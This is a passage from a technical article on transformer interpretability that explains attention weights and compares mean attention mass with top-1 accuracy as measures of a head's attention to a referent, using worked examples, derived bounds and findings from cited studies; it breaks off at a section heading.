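# Mean attention mass and top-1 accuracy as measures of attention to the correct referent

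## Attention heads and what it means to attend to a referent

A reader of "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" easily links "her" to Mary and "he" to John. Nearly all current language models are built on the transformer, a neural-network design with small units called attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. For each head, a researcher can read off a numerical weight for how much a word such as "her" attends to each earlier word. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) reports that in one head of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, "her" attends to "Mary" and "he" attends to "John".

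The referent is the word that the head should pick out, according to a human annotator or a rule. The query position is the place in the text from which the researcher measures attention, here "her" or "he". Researchers usually summarise how well a head does over many examples with two numbers. Mean attention mass is the average weight on the referent, and top-1 accuracy is the share of examples in which the referent gets the largest weight. Both depend on what an attention weight is and on which word the annotator or rule picks as the referent.

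### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. How a word is split can depend on whether a space precedes it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space but can otherwise split into "R" and "alph". Each token occupies one position, and at each position the model keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer then adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

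A layer usually has a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, and a second part that transforms each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers have studied in more detail than most, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total.

By the middle layers, the vector at "Mary" holds more than the word itself. Earlier heads may have added that John came before, or that somebody saw Mary. A picture of attention shows that a head reads from the position of "Mary", but not what it retrieves there, which may be this added information rather than the word.

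### From scores to weights

The formula for attention weights goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to get a query vector and a key vector. To find the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at *j*, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way, and divides it by the square root of the vectors' length in dimensions, *d*. That gives a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares:

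$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}$$

Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that when *d* is large, the dot products push the softmax into regions where its gradients are tiny, which slows training. The sum stops at position *i* because models that generate text hide later positions from earlier ones by setting those scores to minus infinity before the softmax. A head in such a model can attend from a pronoun only to names that come before it.

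In the five-token example "Mary saw John and she", "she" is the query position and *d* = 64, so each dot product is divided by 8. The dot products are invented, and the other numbers are calculated from them.

| Token | Dot product | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 24 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.624 |
| saw | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.031 |
| John | 16 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.230 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.031 |
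| she | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.084 |

Dividing each exponential by their total, 32.19, gives weights that sum to one. "Mary" gets the largest weight, but "saw" and "and" also get some, because the exponential of a finite number is never zero.

If the score of "John" rises from 2 to 3 and the other scores stay the same, the total grows to 44.89 and the weight on "Mary" drops from 0.624 to 0.447, although her match with "she" has not changed. Each weight is a share of the total, so it depends on every other token in view. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* when they tried to explain why heads attend where they do. They could break a single score down into interactions between features at the query position and features at the key position, but the weights also depend on competition between positions, so a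 full explanation has to cover the tokens that received less weight too. The weights also have to add up to one when the text contains nothing the head can use, and heads then often put their weight on a default token such as the first.

In newer models such as Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves computation. But each head has its own queries, so it still has its own row of attention weights.

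### Reading and writing

The weights settle where a head takes information from. What it passes on depends on two more learned matrices. The head multiplies the residual stream at each visible position by a value matrix, adds up the results in proportion to the weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream at the query position:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

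Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the residual stream at position *j*. In the worked row, the head applies its matrices to the residual stream at each position and sums the results, with a weight of 0.624 on "Mary", 0.230 on "John", and smaller weights on the other three positions.

Elhage and colleagues split a head into two circuits. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads, and the output and value matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what it writes. To show that the two can be studied separately, they propose a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record all the attention weights, then runs again with those weights frozen. In an attention-only transformer, everything the second run computes is a linear function of the tokens.

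Attention weights are computed only from queries and keys, so they don't show what information a head passes on. A head with a weight of 0.624 on "Mary" might write "the next word is Mary", only "a woman", or nothing that later layers use, and its attention weights would be the same in each case. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, make the same point about answers that a model has to infer from a text. They note that a head may attend to "Paris" to produce "France", and that two heads with the same attention pattern can pass on entirely different information.

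An attention weight also doesn't show what caused it. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, two sentences that mention Aunt Sally and break off after a second "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally", and their earlier analysis had traced this to attention on the first "Sally". They don't consider this a useful explanation, because it leaves open why the model attended to that token and not to another.

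### Tasks with a right answer

Pronouns are the oldest test case. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues showed two heads that attended sharply from the word "its" to its apparent antecedent. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) systematically tested whether heads do this in BERT, an older model that reads in both directions. They treated each head as a classifier that predicts the word it attends to most, and checked the predictions against a corpus in which annotators had marked which phrases refer to the same thing. Because a text may mention a person several times, any earlier mention counted as correct.

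Later studies often end the text just before the pronoun and instead measure attention from the last token, where the model predicts what comes next. In the sentence about John and Mary, that token is "at". The model might continue with "her" or "them", and if it continues with "them", the referent is Mary and her sister together, so no single token is correct.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder version. A text introduces a technician who goes by "they", then a customer who goes by "she", and then returns to the technician with the pronoun left blank. People make almost no errors on this task, but Vagrant Gautam and colleagues had earlier found that adding one sentence about a second person lowers models' accuracy by 34%. The token a head should attend to is less obvious here, since it could be "technician" or the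 earlier "they". Trinley and colleagues found two routes through the model, one that retrieves the occupation and its pronoun as a unit and another that repeats a pronoun's surface form. An attention score that counts only one of these tokens as the referent will miss heads that use the other.

Indirect object identification is a cleaner example. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used 15 templates and random single-token names to build unfinished prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is the name that appears only once. The query position is the final "to", the referent is "Mary", and the two occurrences of "John" are the obvious competitors. GPT-2 small scores the correct name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, so a researcher can be confident that there is a working mechanism to find.

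On the same task, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports that a transformer with one layer and one head gives each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. The head's OV circuit writes correctly, raising the score of each name the head attends to, but its QK circuit spreads attention about equally over both names, so the two contributions cancel out. The framework of Elhage and colleagues suggests an explanation. Queries and keys in a first layer can draw only on the tokens themselves and their positions, so without an earlier head, nothing at "Mary" records that the other name occurs twice.

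In code, the correct referent of a variable is beyond dispute. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on 17-line programs made of assignments such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, mixed with irrelevant chains, and asked it for the value of one variable. The trained model answered more than 99.9% of test programs correctly. Even so, it is ambiguous which token a head should attend to. Wu and colleagues found that, for most kinds of program, the value moves along the chain over successive layers, first from the "8" to the "b" on the next line. A head in a later layer can therefore retrieve the value 8 without giving any weight to the token "8".

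In long texts, the referent is a span. The usual set-up hides a short statement that holds the answer (the needle) in a long stretch of unrelated text (the haystack). Gema and colleagues used contexts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *MultAttnAttrib*, used a similar set-up with real documents that mix text and images. They had a model write each question from a chosen piece of evidence, so they knew the correct source from the start. Human annotators checked a sample of 689 items and judged that the labelled source supported the answer for 91.9% of them. Roughly one label in twelve is therefore in doubt, and when a head fails on one of those items, the label may be wrong.

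### Intervening on a head, and what it costs

A head is causally important to the extent that altering or removing it changes the model's behaviour. A head's attention to the correct referent does not establish that importance.

Ablation removes a head's output, either by setting it to zero (zero ablation) or by replacing it with its average over a set of texts (mean ablation). Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on the head's average output.

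Activation patching replaces a model component's output on one input with its output on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves one component's output, then runs the Colosseum prompt with the saved output in place of the original. If the prediction moves toward "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark.

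These experiments take a lot of compute because each component needs its own run of the model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. For 1,000 examples and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, that comes to about a million runs, or forward passes. A more complex method in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) moves each head from one value to the other in ten steps. It takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt on the same model and was estimated to need about 25 days of GPU time. By contrast, a single forward pass per example gives the attention weights for all 1,024 heads.

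Reading attention weights now has a smaller compute advantage over patching. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes attribution patching, a linear approximation to activation patching that scores every component at once with two forward passes and one backward pass per example. Its scores are approximate, and it needs a second, altered prompt and a decision about which change in the output to count. Attention weights need only the text and a label for the referent. They can also be useful on their own. Tran and colleagues used the attention of eight selected heads to find the evidence behind an answer in about a seventh of the time needed to prompt the model for citations. They did not select those heads by attention to the evidence alone, because a head that attends to the right passage scores high whether or not the model retrieves anything through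 it.

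## How the two metrics are computed and how far they constrain each other

In the worked row for "Mary saw John and she", the head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.624 and every other token 0.230 or less. If Mary is the referent, the row adds 0.624 to the head's total attention mass and counts as a hit for top-1 accuracy. If the annotator had picked John, the row would add 0.230 and count as a miss. A researcher then averages each measure over many examples. The results depend on where the researcher measures from, how they treat a name that spans two tokens, and whether they look at one head or at the average of many. Some of these choices change the results by tens of percentage points.

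### The formulas

Take one head and *N* examples. Example *e* has a query position *q<sub>e</sub>* and a set of referent tokens *R<sub>e</sub>*, which often contains just one token. Let *a<sub>e</sub>* be the weight on the referent in that example, summed over its tokens. Then

$$a_e = \sum_{j \in R_e} \alpha^{(e)}_{q_e j}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N} a_e, \qquad A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{j}\, \alpha^{(e)}_{q_e j} \in R_e\right]$$

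The mean attention mass *m* is the attention weight on the referent, averaged over examples. The top-1 accuracy *A* is the fraction of examples in which the position with the largest weight belongs to the referent. How the other tokens share the remaining weight doesn't affect mass, but it can affect accuracy, which depends only on which position has the largest weight. A example where that position belongs to the referent therefore counts the same whether its weight is 0.12 or 0.99.

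The two metrics agree when a head always puts nearly all its attention on a single token. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found a head in GPT-2 small that almost always attends to the previous token. In their Wikipedia sentences, the previous token was directly grammatically related to the current one 42% of the time, and the share of the head's attention that fell on grammatically related tokens was also 0.42. Its top-1 accuracy must be close to 0.42 too, because the attention mass on related tokens is near 1 when the head's top token is related and near 0 when it isn't.

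### The same metrics under other names

Researchers often use mean attention mass but seldom call it that. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool for browsing a model's attention heads, which users can sort by "induction score", among other measures. Induction heads continue repeated text. If the tokens A and B appear in a row and A appears again later, an induction head attends from the second A back to B and copies it. The induction score is the head's average attention weight from the second A to B in ordinary text, so it is a mean attention mass with B as the referent.

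An older version of the score used repeated random strings instead of ordinary text, and researchers still compute it that way. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses 128 test sequences, each made of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. The advantage of random tokens is that the repetition is the only cue to where a head should attend.

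The score is only as accurate as the rule that picks the referent. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". It works like an induction head but matches on the "ee" sound rather than the token, so the induction score doesn't count this attention.

*HeadVis* also reports a measure similar to top-1 accuracy. For another head, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country although one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head's attention from the country's name gives more weight to the foreign city than to any of the other four. This measure compares only five tokens, so another token in the sentence may have received the largest weight.

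*InfoMem* (2026) defines two scores, ATTN-MASS and ATTN-TOP1. For each token of an answer, ATTN-TOP1 takes the largest attention weight on any token of a given passage, then averages these maxima. Despite its name, it is not an accuracy, because a passage can score well even if tokens outside it received more weight for every answer token.

### Match and mass in machine translation

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) was an early study to report both metrics. It examined whether attention in translation systems works as word alignment, which pairs each word of a translation with the word or words it translates. The systems were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and had a single row of attention weights for each output word, so there were no heads to choose between. The labels came from fast-align, a statistical program that aligns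 the words of two sentences without using the network.

"Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation" reports top-1 accuracy as a "match score", the share of output words for which the aligned input word received the highest attention. It reports mean attention mass as a "probability mass score", which adds up the attention on the aligned words.

Both metrics needed extra rules because fast-align works on whole words and the networks worked on word fragments. If the network split an input word, the word's weight was the sum of the weights on its fragments. If it split an output word, the word's attention row was the average of its fragments' rows. Both metrics excluded output words that fast-align paired with nothing. When fast-align paired an output word with several input words, say *n*, the mass score was the sum of the weights on all *n*, and the match score counted a hit if those *n*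 words were the *n* most attended.

| Translation direction | Match score | Probability mass score |
|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |

Leaving German to English aside, the two scores rank the systems differently. The two Russian systems have the lowest match scores of the five and the highest mass scores. They pick the aligned word less often than the Czech systems do, but put more weight on it on average. The gaps are only a few points, but the system with the best attention would be different under each score.

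The German-to-English system failed on both metrics but translated well. When Koehn and Knowles plotted its attention for a sample sentence, every alignment point seemed to be off by one position. They knew of no intuitive explanation and had seen equally large mismatches with other training data. *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) had already reported that the attention maxima in some models were consistently shifted by one token.

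*Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) suggests a possible cause: the network's own connections may pass the relevant information to a neighbouring position before attention is applied, and attention then learns to fetch it from there. This fits transformers, where the vector at a position soon holds information about more than the token there. If this is right, the system attended to the correct information even though the label marked a different position. Neither metric can distinguish this from a system that attends to the wrong word.

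### Where to measure from

A shift by one position can also arise on the query side. A translation model outputs one word at a time, and each word becomes input for the next step. To find which source word corresponds to "house", a researcher can look at attention in the step that outputs "house" or in the next step, which takes "house" as input.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, compared the earlier and later steps in transformers with six decoder layers. For each layer, they averaged the weights over the heads, picked the source word with the largest average, and scored these choices by alignment error rate, which measures disagreement with human alignments and is zero at best. In the fifth layer of the German-to-English model, the error was 33.3% at the earlier step and 80.5% at the later one. The third layer did best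 at the later step, with an error of 20.9%. By combining both translation directions and choosing the layer and step well, Chen and colleagues reduced the error to 17.9%, compared with 28.1% for the usual method.

To find the reason, they used a small trained network to recover words from the decoder's internal vectors. It recovered the word just read more than 98% of the time from any layer, but the word about to be written only 83.5% of the time from the best layer. The vector at the later step, when the decoder has just read the word, therefore represents that word better, at least in the lower layers.

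Measuring attention from a pronoun can give a different result than measuring it from the token before, because a head that helps predict "her" after "he waved at" may attend to Mary from "at" and to something else from "her".

Some studies avoid the choice by averaging over several query positions. *InfoMem* averages over all the tokens of the answer, and *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), a study of how models match idioms across languages, averages over a fixed set of positions in the generated text. Averaging hides differences between positions. If a head gives the referent 0.9 from the first of three answer tokens and nothing from the other two, its average is 0.3, the same as for a head that gives 0.3 from each.

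### Referents of several tokens

Suppose the referent is a passage of 100 tokens with a weight of 0.005 each, and a five-token sentence elsewhere has a weight of 0.04 per token. The passage's weights total 0.5 and the sentence's total 0.2. The passage therefore ranks first if the researcher sums the weights, but the sentence ranks first if they average over tokens or take the largest single weight.

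All three methods are in use. *G-IdiomAlign* sums attention over the span. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), which deals with questions that require facts from more than one document, divides the sum by the span's length. ATTN-TOP1 takes the maximum. Summing has the clearest meaning, since it gives the share of the head's attention that goes to the referent, but it favours long spans. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a context will score 0.5 on a referent that fills half of it. Dividing by length removes this advantage but favours short spans, because a head that concentrates its attention on one or two tokens of a long passage then scores low.

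Top-1 accuracy likewise depends on whether tokens or whole words are compared. Suppose the two fragments of "Ralph", "R" and "alph", receive 0.25 each and "Mary" receives 0.35. "Mary" ranks first among tokens, but "Ralph" ranks first among whole words, with 0.5. Clark and colleagues compared whole words for BERT, whose tokenizer had split about 8% of the words in their data. Like Koehn and Knowles, they summed the weights going to a split word and averaged the weights coming from one. Both steps keep each row's total at one. When picking the word that received the most attention, they excluded the word the attention came from.

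The averaging step is better suited to BERT than to GPT-2 or Qwen3. In those two models, the first fragment of a word cannot attend to the second, so the average combines a query computed before the word was complete with one computed after.

Even when the units are settled, researchers can disagree about which token is correct. Clark and colleagues report 80.5% accuracy for one BERT head on possessives, counting the token "'s" as correct although the standard annotation marks a different word. The head behaves consistently under either convention, but its accuracy depends on which one the researcher adopts.

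### Several correct tokens

When an example has several correct tokens, the simplest rule is to put them all in *R<sub>e</sub>*. Mass is then the total attention on those tokens, and accuracy counts a top-1 choice of any of them as correct. This rule suits coreference, where one mention of Mary is often as good as another. It is too lenient for a task that requires every item, because a head that always attends to the same one of four items gets a perfect score.

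*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) deals with such a task, in which a model has to count how often a target occurs in a long text. It scores heads by both the total weight on the targets and how evenly they share it. Let *M* be the total weight on *K* occurrences, and let *H* be the entropy of the way that weight is divided among them, a measure of evenness. The exponential of *H* is then the effective number of occurrences the head attends to, and the score is

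$$B = M \cdot \frac{\exp(H)}{K}$$

Suppose two heads each put a total weight of 0.8 on four occurrences. A head that spreads this weight equally has an effective number of 4 and a score of 0.8, while a head that puts it all on one occurrence has an effective number of 1 and a score of 0.2. Mean attention mass would be 0.8 for both, and top-1 accuracy would normally count both as hits. Koehn and Knowles' rule for words with several partners is a strict alternative, since it counts a miss if any partner falls outside the top *n*.

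### Averaging over heads and over examples

Many studies average the attention weights over all the heads of a layer before computing either metric. This saves effort, but it can hide individual heads that attend strongly to the correct referent. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a model that answers multiple-choice questions, in which each option has a name, a description and a marker token from which the model reads the option's score. The head-averaged weight from a marker to its own option's name was about 5% in a typical layer, but one head in layer 16 put 74.8% of its attention on the name, and 21 of the model's 448 heads put more than 30% there. Because each layer has 16 heads, the strongest head adds less than five percentage points to its layer's average.

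Averaging over layers can be worse. When Chen and colleagues averaged over all six layers at the later step instead of using the best one, the German–English error rose from 17.9% to 45.5%. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* found that taking the maximum over heads, which could preserve the sharp ones, gave worse alignments than summing. This is probably because any head that attends strongly to an irrelevant token can determine the maximum.

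Researchers also combine examples in different ways. Vig and Belinkov added up the attention to a given kind of token from every position in every sentence of their corpus, then divided by the total attention, so a 40-word sentence counts four times as much as a 10-word one. *G-IdiomAlign* picks the ten highest-scoring heads in each example and counts how often each head is among them, which favors heads that often score fairly well over heads that occasionally score extremely well.

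### What one metric implies about the other

For single-token referents, we can calculate exactly how low a head's accuracy can be if its mean mass is, for example, 0.6. We assume that the mass and the maximum are both taken over the same *n* visible tokens, or at most *n* if the examples differ in length.

Top-1 accuracy sets a lower bound on mean attention mass. In a hit, the referent has the largest of *n* weights that sum to one, so its weight is at least the average, 1/*n*. In a miss, its weight is at least zero. Hits make up a share *A* of the examples, so the mean mass is at least *A*/*n*.

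For the upper bound, the misses matter. In a hit, the referent's weight is at most 1. In a miss, some competitor has at least as much weight as the referent, and the two together cannot exceed 1, so the referent has at most one half. The mean is therefore at most *A* × 1 + (1 − *A*) × ½, which simplifies to (1 + *A*)/2. Together:

$$\frac{A}{n} \;\le\; m \;\le\; \frac{1+A}{2}$$

Solving the right-hand side for *A* gives *A* ≥ 2*m* − 1. A head with a mean mass of 0.6 must attend most to the referent in at least 20% of the examples, and one with a mean mass of 0.9 in at least 80%. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a head in Pythia-14M, a very small language model, that places an average weight of 0.76 on the word that settles the meaning of an ambiguous one, such as "marinated" or "friendly" with "lamb". If each disambiguating word is a single token, the head must give it the most weight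 in at least 52% of the sentences.

The guarantee no longer holds when the mean mass is one half or less. The left-hand side gives *A* ≤ *nm*, which restricts accuracy only when the mean mass is below 1/*n*, the mass a head would give the referent if it spread its attention evenly. Between 1/*n* and one half (0.001 to 0.5 in a context of 1,000 tokens), any accuracy from 0 to 100% is possible.

The upper bound has a counterpart in the theory of voting among classifiers, programs that each assign an input to a category. The error rate of a weighted vote is at most twice that of a single classifier drawn at random in proportion to its weight. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* by noting that the vote is wrong only when classifiers with at least half of the total weight are wrong. They trace the result to Langford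 and Shawe-Taylor (2002), and *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) lists it as the "factor-two bound".

The theorem applies to attention if each weight is treated as its token's share of the vote. A token drawn at random according to the weights is the referent with probability *m*, and the token with the largest share is the referent with probability *A*. The theorem then becomes 1 − *A* ≤ 2(1 − *m*), which is the upper bound rearranged.

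Masegosa and colleagues add that the factor of two is loose in most practical cases, because the vote is usually more accurate than the random draw. The bound is also loose for Koehn and Knowles's translation systems. If every word had exactly one partner, the mass score of 63.3% for Czech to English would guarantee a match score of at least 26.6%, but the measured match score was 78.0%.

The upper bound fails when the researcher sums the mass over a span but takes the maximum over single tokens. Say the referent has four tokens with a weight of 0.19 each and a comma has 0.24. The mass on the referent is 0.76, but the comma wins. If this happens in every example, the mean mass is 0.76 and the accuracy is zero, although the bound would allow a mass of at most 0.5. The step that breaks is the one about misses. The winning competitor has to beat each token of the referent separately, and it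 no longer has to match their sum. For a span of *k* tokens, the referent's share in a miss can reach *k*/(*k* + 1), and the bound becomes

$$m \le \frac{k+A}{k+1}$$

A head could put 95% of its attention on a 20-token needle in every example and still have a top-1 accuracy of zero. If the researcher divides the whole text into words or sentences and compares the total attention on each, the original bound holds again, with *n* as the number of units. The lower bound also holds for spans, but it fails if the researcher excludes special tokens only when finding the maximum, because the referent can then rank first with less than 1/*n* of the attention.

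The kind of disagreement that the bounds allow does occur in trained models. Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, asked professional translators to mark the words that helped them translate an ambiguous pronoun, and compared the marks with a model's attention. Their measures included the attention mass on the marked words and the number of tokens one has to check, in order of attention, before reaching a marked one. When the model's decoder attended to its own earlier output, the marked words received a mass of 0.10, against 0.04 for attention spread evenly. By rank, the same attention was slightly worse than even attention, with 13.5 checks against 12.6.

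Yin and colleagues then trained two models to attend to the marked words. In the decoder's attention to its own output, one model reached a mass of 0.31 and needed 10.0 checks, while the other reached a mass of 0.20 and needed 5.8 checks. The two metrics therefore rank the models in opposite order.

### Three heads with the same mean mass

Three hypothetical heads illustrate the difference. Each attends over eleven tokens, one of which is the referent, and each has a mean attention mass of 0.45 on the referent.

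| Head | Weight on the referent | Largest weight on another token | Mean mass | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.45 in every example | 0.055 | 0.45 | 100% |
| Q | 0.9 in half of the examples, 0 in the rest | 0.01 in the first half, 0.1 in the rest | 0.45 | 50% |
| R | 0.45 in every example | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0% |

Head P spreads the remaining 0.55 thinly over ten tokens, so the referent receives far more attention than any other token. Head Q puts most of its attention on the referent half of the time and otherwise spreads it evenly over the other tokens. Head R puts exactly as much attention on the referent as P does, but always puts slightly more on one competitor. All three satisfy the bounds, because a mean mass of 0.45 among eleven tokens is compatible with any top-1 accuracy.

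Accuracy changes only when the referent gains or loses the highest weight. If P's weight on the referent fell to 0.10 and the other ten tokens received 0.09 each, its accuracy would still be 100%, but its mean mass would be less than a quarter of what it was. Moving 0.03 of R's attention from the competitor to the referent would bring the referent's weight to 0.48 and the competitor's to 0.47. This would raise R's mean mass by only 0.03 but its accuracy from 0 to 100%.

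Averaging the weights over heads before computing the metrics can change top-1 accuracy, but it leaves mean mass the same. Suppose the three heads work on the same examples. Where Q succeeds, the average weight on the referent is 0.6. Where Q fails, it is 0.3, and the competitor that R weights most heavily averages about 0.22, since P and Q give it little. The referent has the largest average weight in every example, so top-1 accuracy is 100%, although Q misses the referent half of the time and R never ranks it first. The mean mass is 0.45, as it is for each head alone, because the order of averaging doesn't affect a mean.

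## What mean attention mass hides: mixed cases and context length

Heads P and Q from the last table both have a mean attention mass of 0.45, but P gives the referent 0.45 in every example, while Q gives it 0.9 in half of them and nothing in the rest. Anyone who sees only the mean would expect a weight near 0.45 in a typical example, but Q never gives the referent such a weight. The mean also depends on the length of the text. In a long text, a head can give the referent much less weight than in a short one, even if it scores the referent just as far above the other tokens, because more tokens share the attention.

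### How much a mean leaves open

Because weights lie between 0 and 1, their mean limits how much they can vary across examples. If the mean is *m*, the standard deviation, which measures how far single examples stray from the mean, is at most √(*m*(1 − *m*)). It reaches this limit when the head gives the referent all of its attention in a fraction *m* of the examples and none in the rest. For a mean of 0.45, the limit is 0.497. Q's standard deviation is close to that, at 0.45, and P's is zero.

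There is a similar limit on how often a head attends strongly. Let *s* be the share of examples in which the referent gets a weight of at least *t*. These examples add at least *t* each to the total, so *s* cannot exceed *m*/*t*. They also add at most 1 each, and the others add less than *t*, so *m* is at most *s* + (1 − *s*)*t*. Together:

$$\frac{m-t}{1-t} \;\le\; s \;\le\; \frac{m}{t}$$

Mean attention mass is least informative about individual examples when it is near the middle of the scale. If the mean is 0.45, the referent could get half of the attention or more in anywhere from 0% to 90% of the examples. If the mean is 0.9, the referent must get half or more in at least 80% of them.

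### A previous-token head with a high grammar score

The previous-token head in GPT-2 small is a real case of such a mixture. Researchers call it head 4-11, for layer 4, head 11, counting both from zero. Vig and Belinkov came across it when they tested how well attention follows dependencies, the grammatical links between pairs of words such as a verb and its subject. Their dependency alignment is the share of a head's attention that runs along such links:

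$$\text{DepAl} = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)\, \text{dep}(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

The sums run over the sentences *x*, the query positions *i* and the positions *j* that each *i* can attend to, and dep is 1 for a linked pair and 0 otherwise. Vig and Belinkov left out attention to the first token of each sentence, which many heads use as a default. The remaining weights for each query position no longer sum to one, so positions that attend mostly to the first token contribute little to the alignment. Suppose one position puts 0.9 of its attention on a linked word, another puts 0.1 on an unlinked word, and both put the rest on the first token. The alignment is 0.9, but the mean attention mass on linked words is 0.45.

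Head 4-11 had the highest alignment of all 144 heads, at 0.42, but the score only reflects how often the previous token happens to be a linked word. Nearly all of the weights behind it are close to 1 or 0, so the standard deviation is near the maximum for that mean. A head that follows grammar and gives linked words a little under half of its attention could have the same mean.

Vig and Belinkov had expected heads that attend by position to align poorly with grammar, since they ignore the words. To identify such heads they defined a second measure, attention variability:

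$$\text{Variability} = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \left|\alpha_{ij}(x) - \bar{\alpha}_{ij}\right|}{2\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

Here *ᾱ<sub>ij</sub>* is the average weight from position *i* to position *j* over all sentences. A head that attends from the seventh token to the sixth in every sentence never deviates from this average and scores 0. A head that puts all of its weight on one of *k* positions, each equally often, scores (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is 0.5 for two positions and 0.9 for ten. Head 4-11 scored 0.004, the lowest value in the model. Vig and Belinkov used only the first ten tokens of each sentence to have enough data at every position.

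The low score shows that head 4-11 does not respond to grammar. A high score would not have shown that it does, because a head that attends to irrelevant words also scores high if those words are in different positions. Not all positional heads have high alignment. One head in layer 0 attends to the current token and another attends about evenly to all earlier tokens, and their alignments were only 0.04 and 0.10.

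Splitting the cases by distance would separate the two explanations. Head 4-11 gives the linked word nearly all of its attention when that word is the previous token, and almost none when it is further back. A head that followed grammar weakly would give the linked word about 0.42 of its attention in both groups.

### An even split between two names

A middling score can also come from a head that divides its attention the same way every time. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* trains its small models on a simplified version of the task. Each prompt has a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and a final marker. At the final marker, the model has to predict the name that occurs only once. Six names give 60 possible prompts, and the first name is the correct answer in half of them.

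The model with one layer and one head attends about equally to both names, so it cannot tell them apart. A histogram of its attention weight on the correct name would have a single peak, and splitting the prompts by which name is repeated would change the histogram little.

With two heads in the same layer, the model answers every prompt correctly. The first head still attends to both names in every prompt, and its pattern stays the same when all names are given the same averaged embedding, so it must rely on position. The improvement comes from the second head, which attends to the repetition and to whichever of the first two names is not repeated. In a heatmap averaged over all 60 prompts, the second head's attention seems to spread over all three names, but separate heatmaps for the two kinds of prompt show that it switches between the first two. The combined heatmap hides this because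 it averages attention at fixed positions. Mean attention mass avoids the problem in this case because it tracks the correct name wherever it appears.

More attention to the correct name doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. In the same study, a two-head model was trained without position information. Both of its heads attended most to the correct name, yet its accuracy was only about 70%, compared with 100% for the model whose first head never distinguishes the two names.

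### Averaging over query positions and heads

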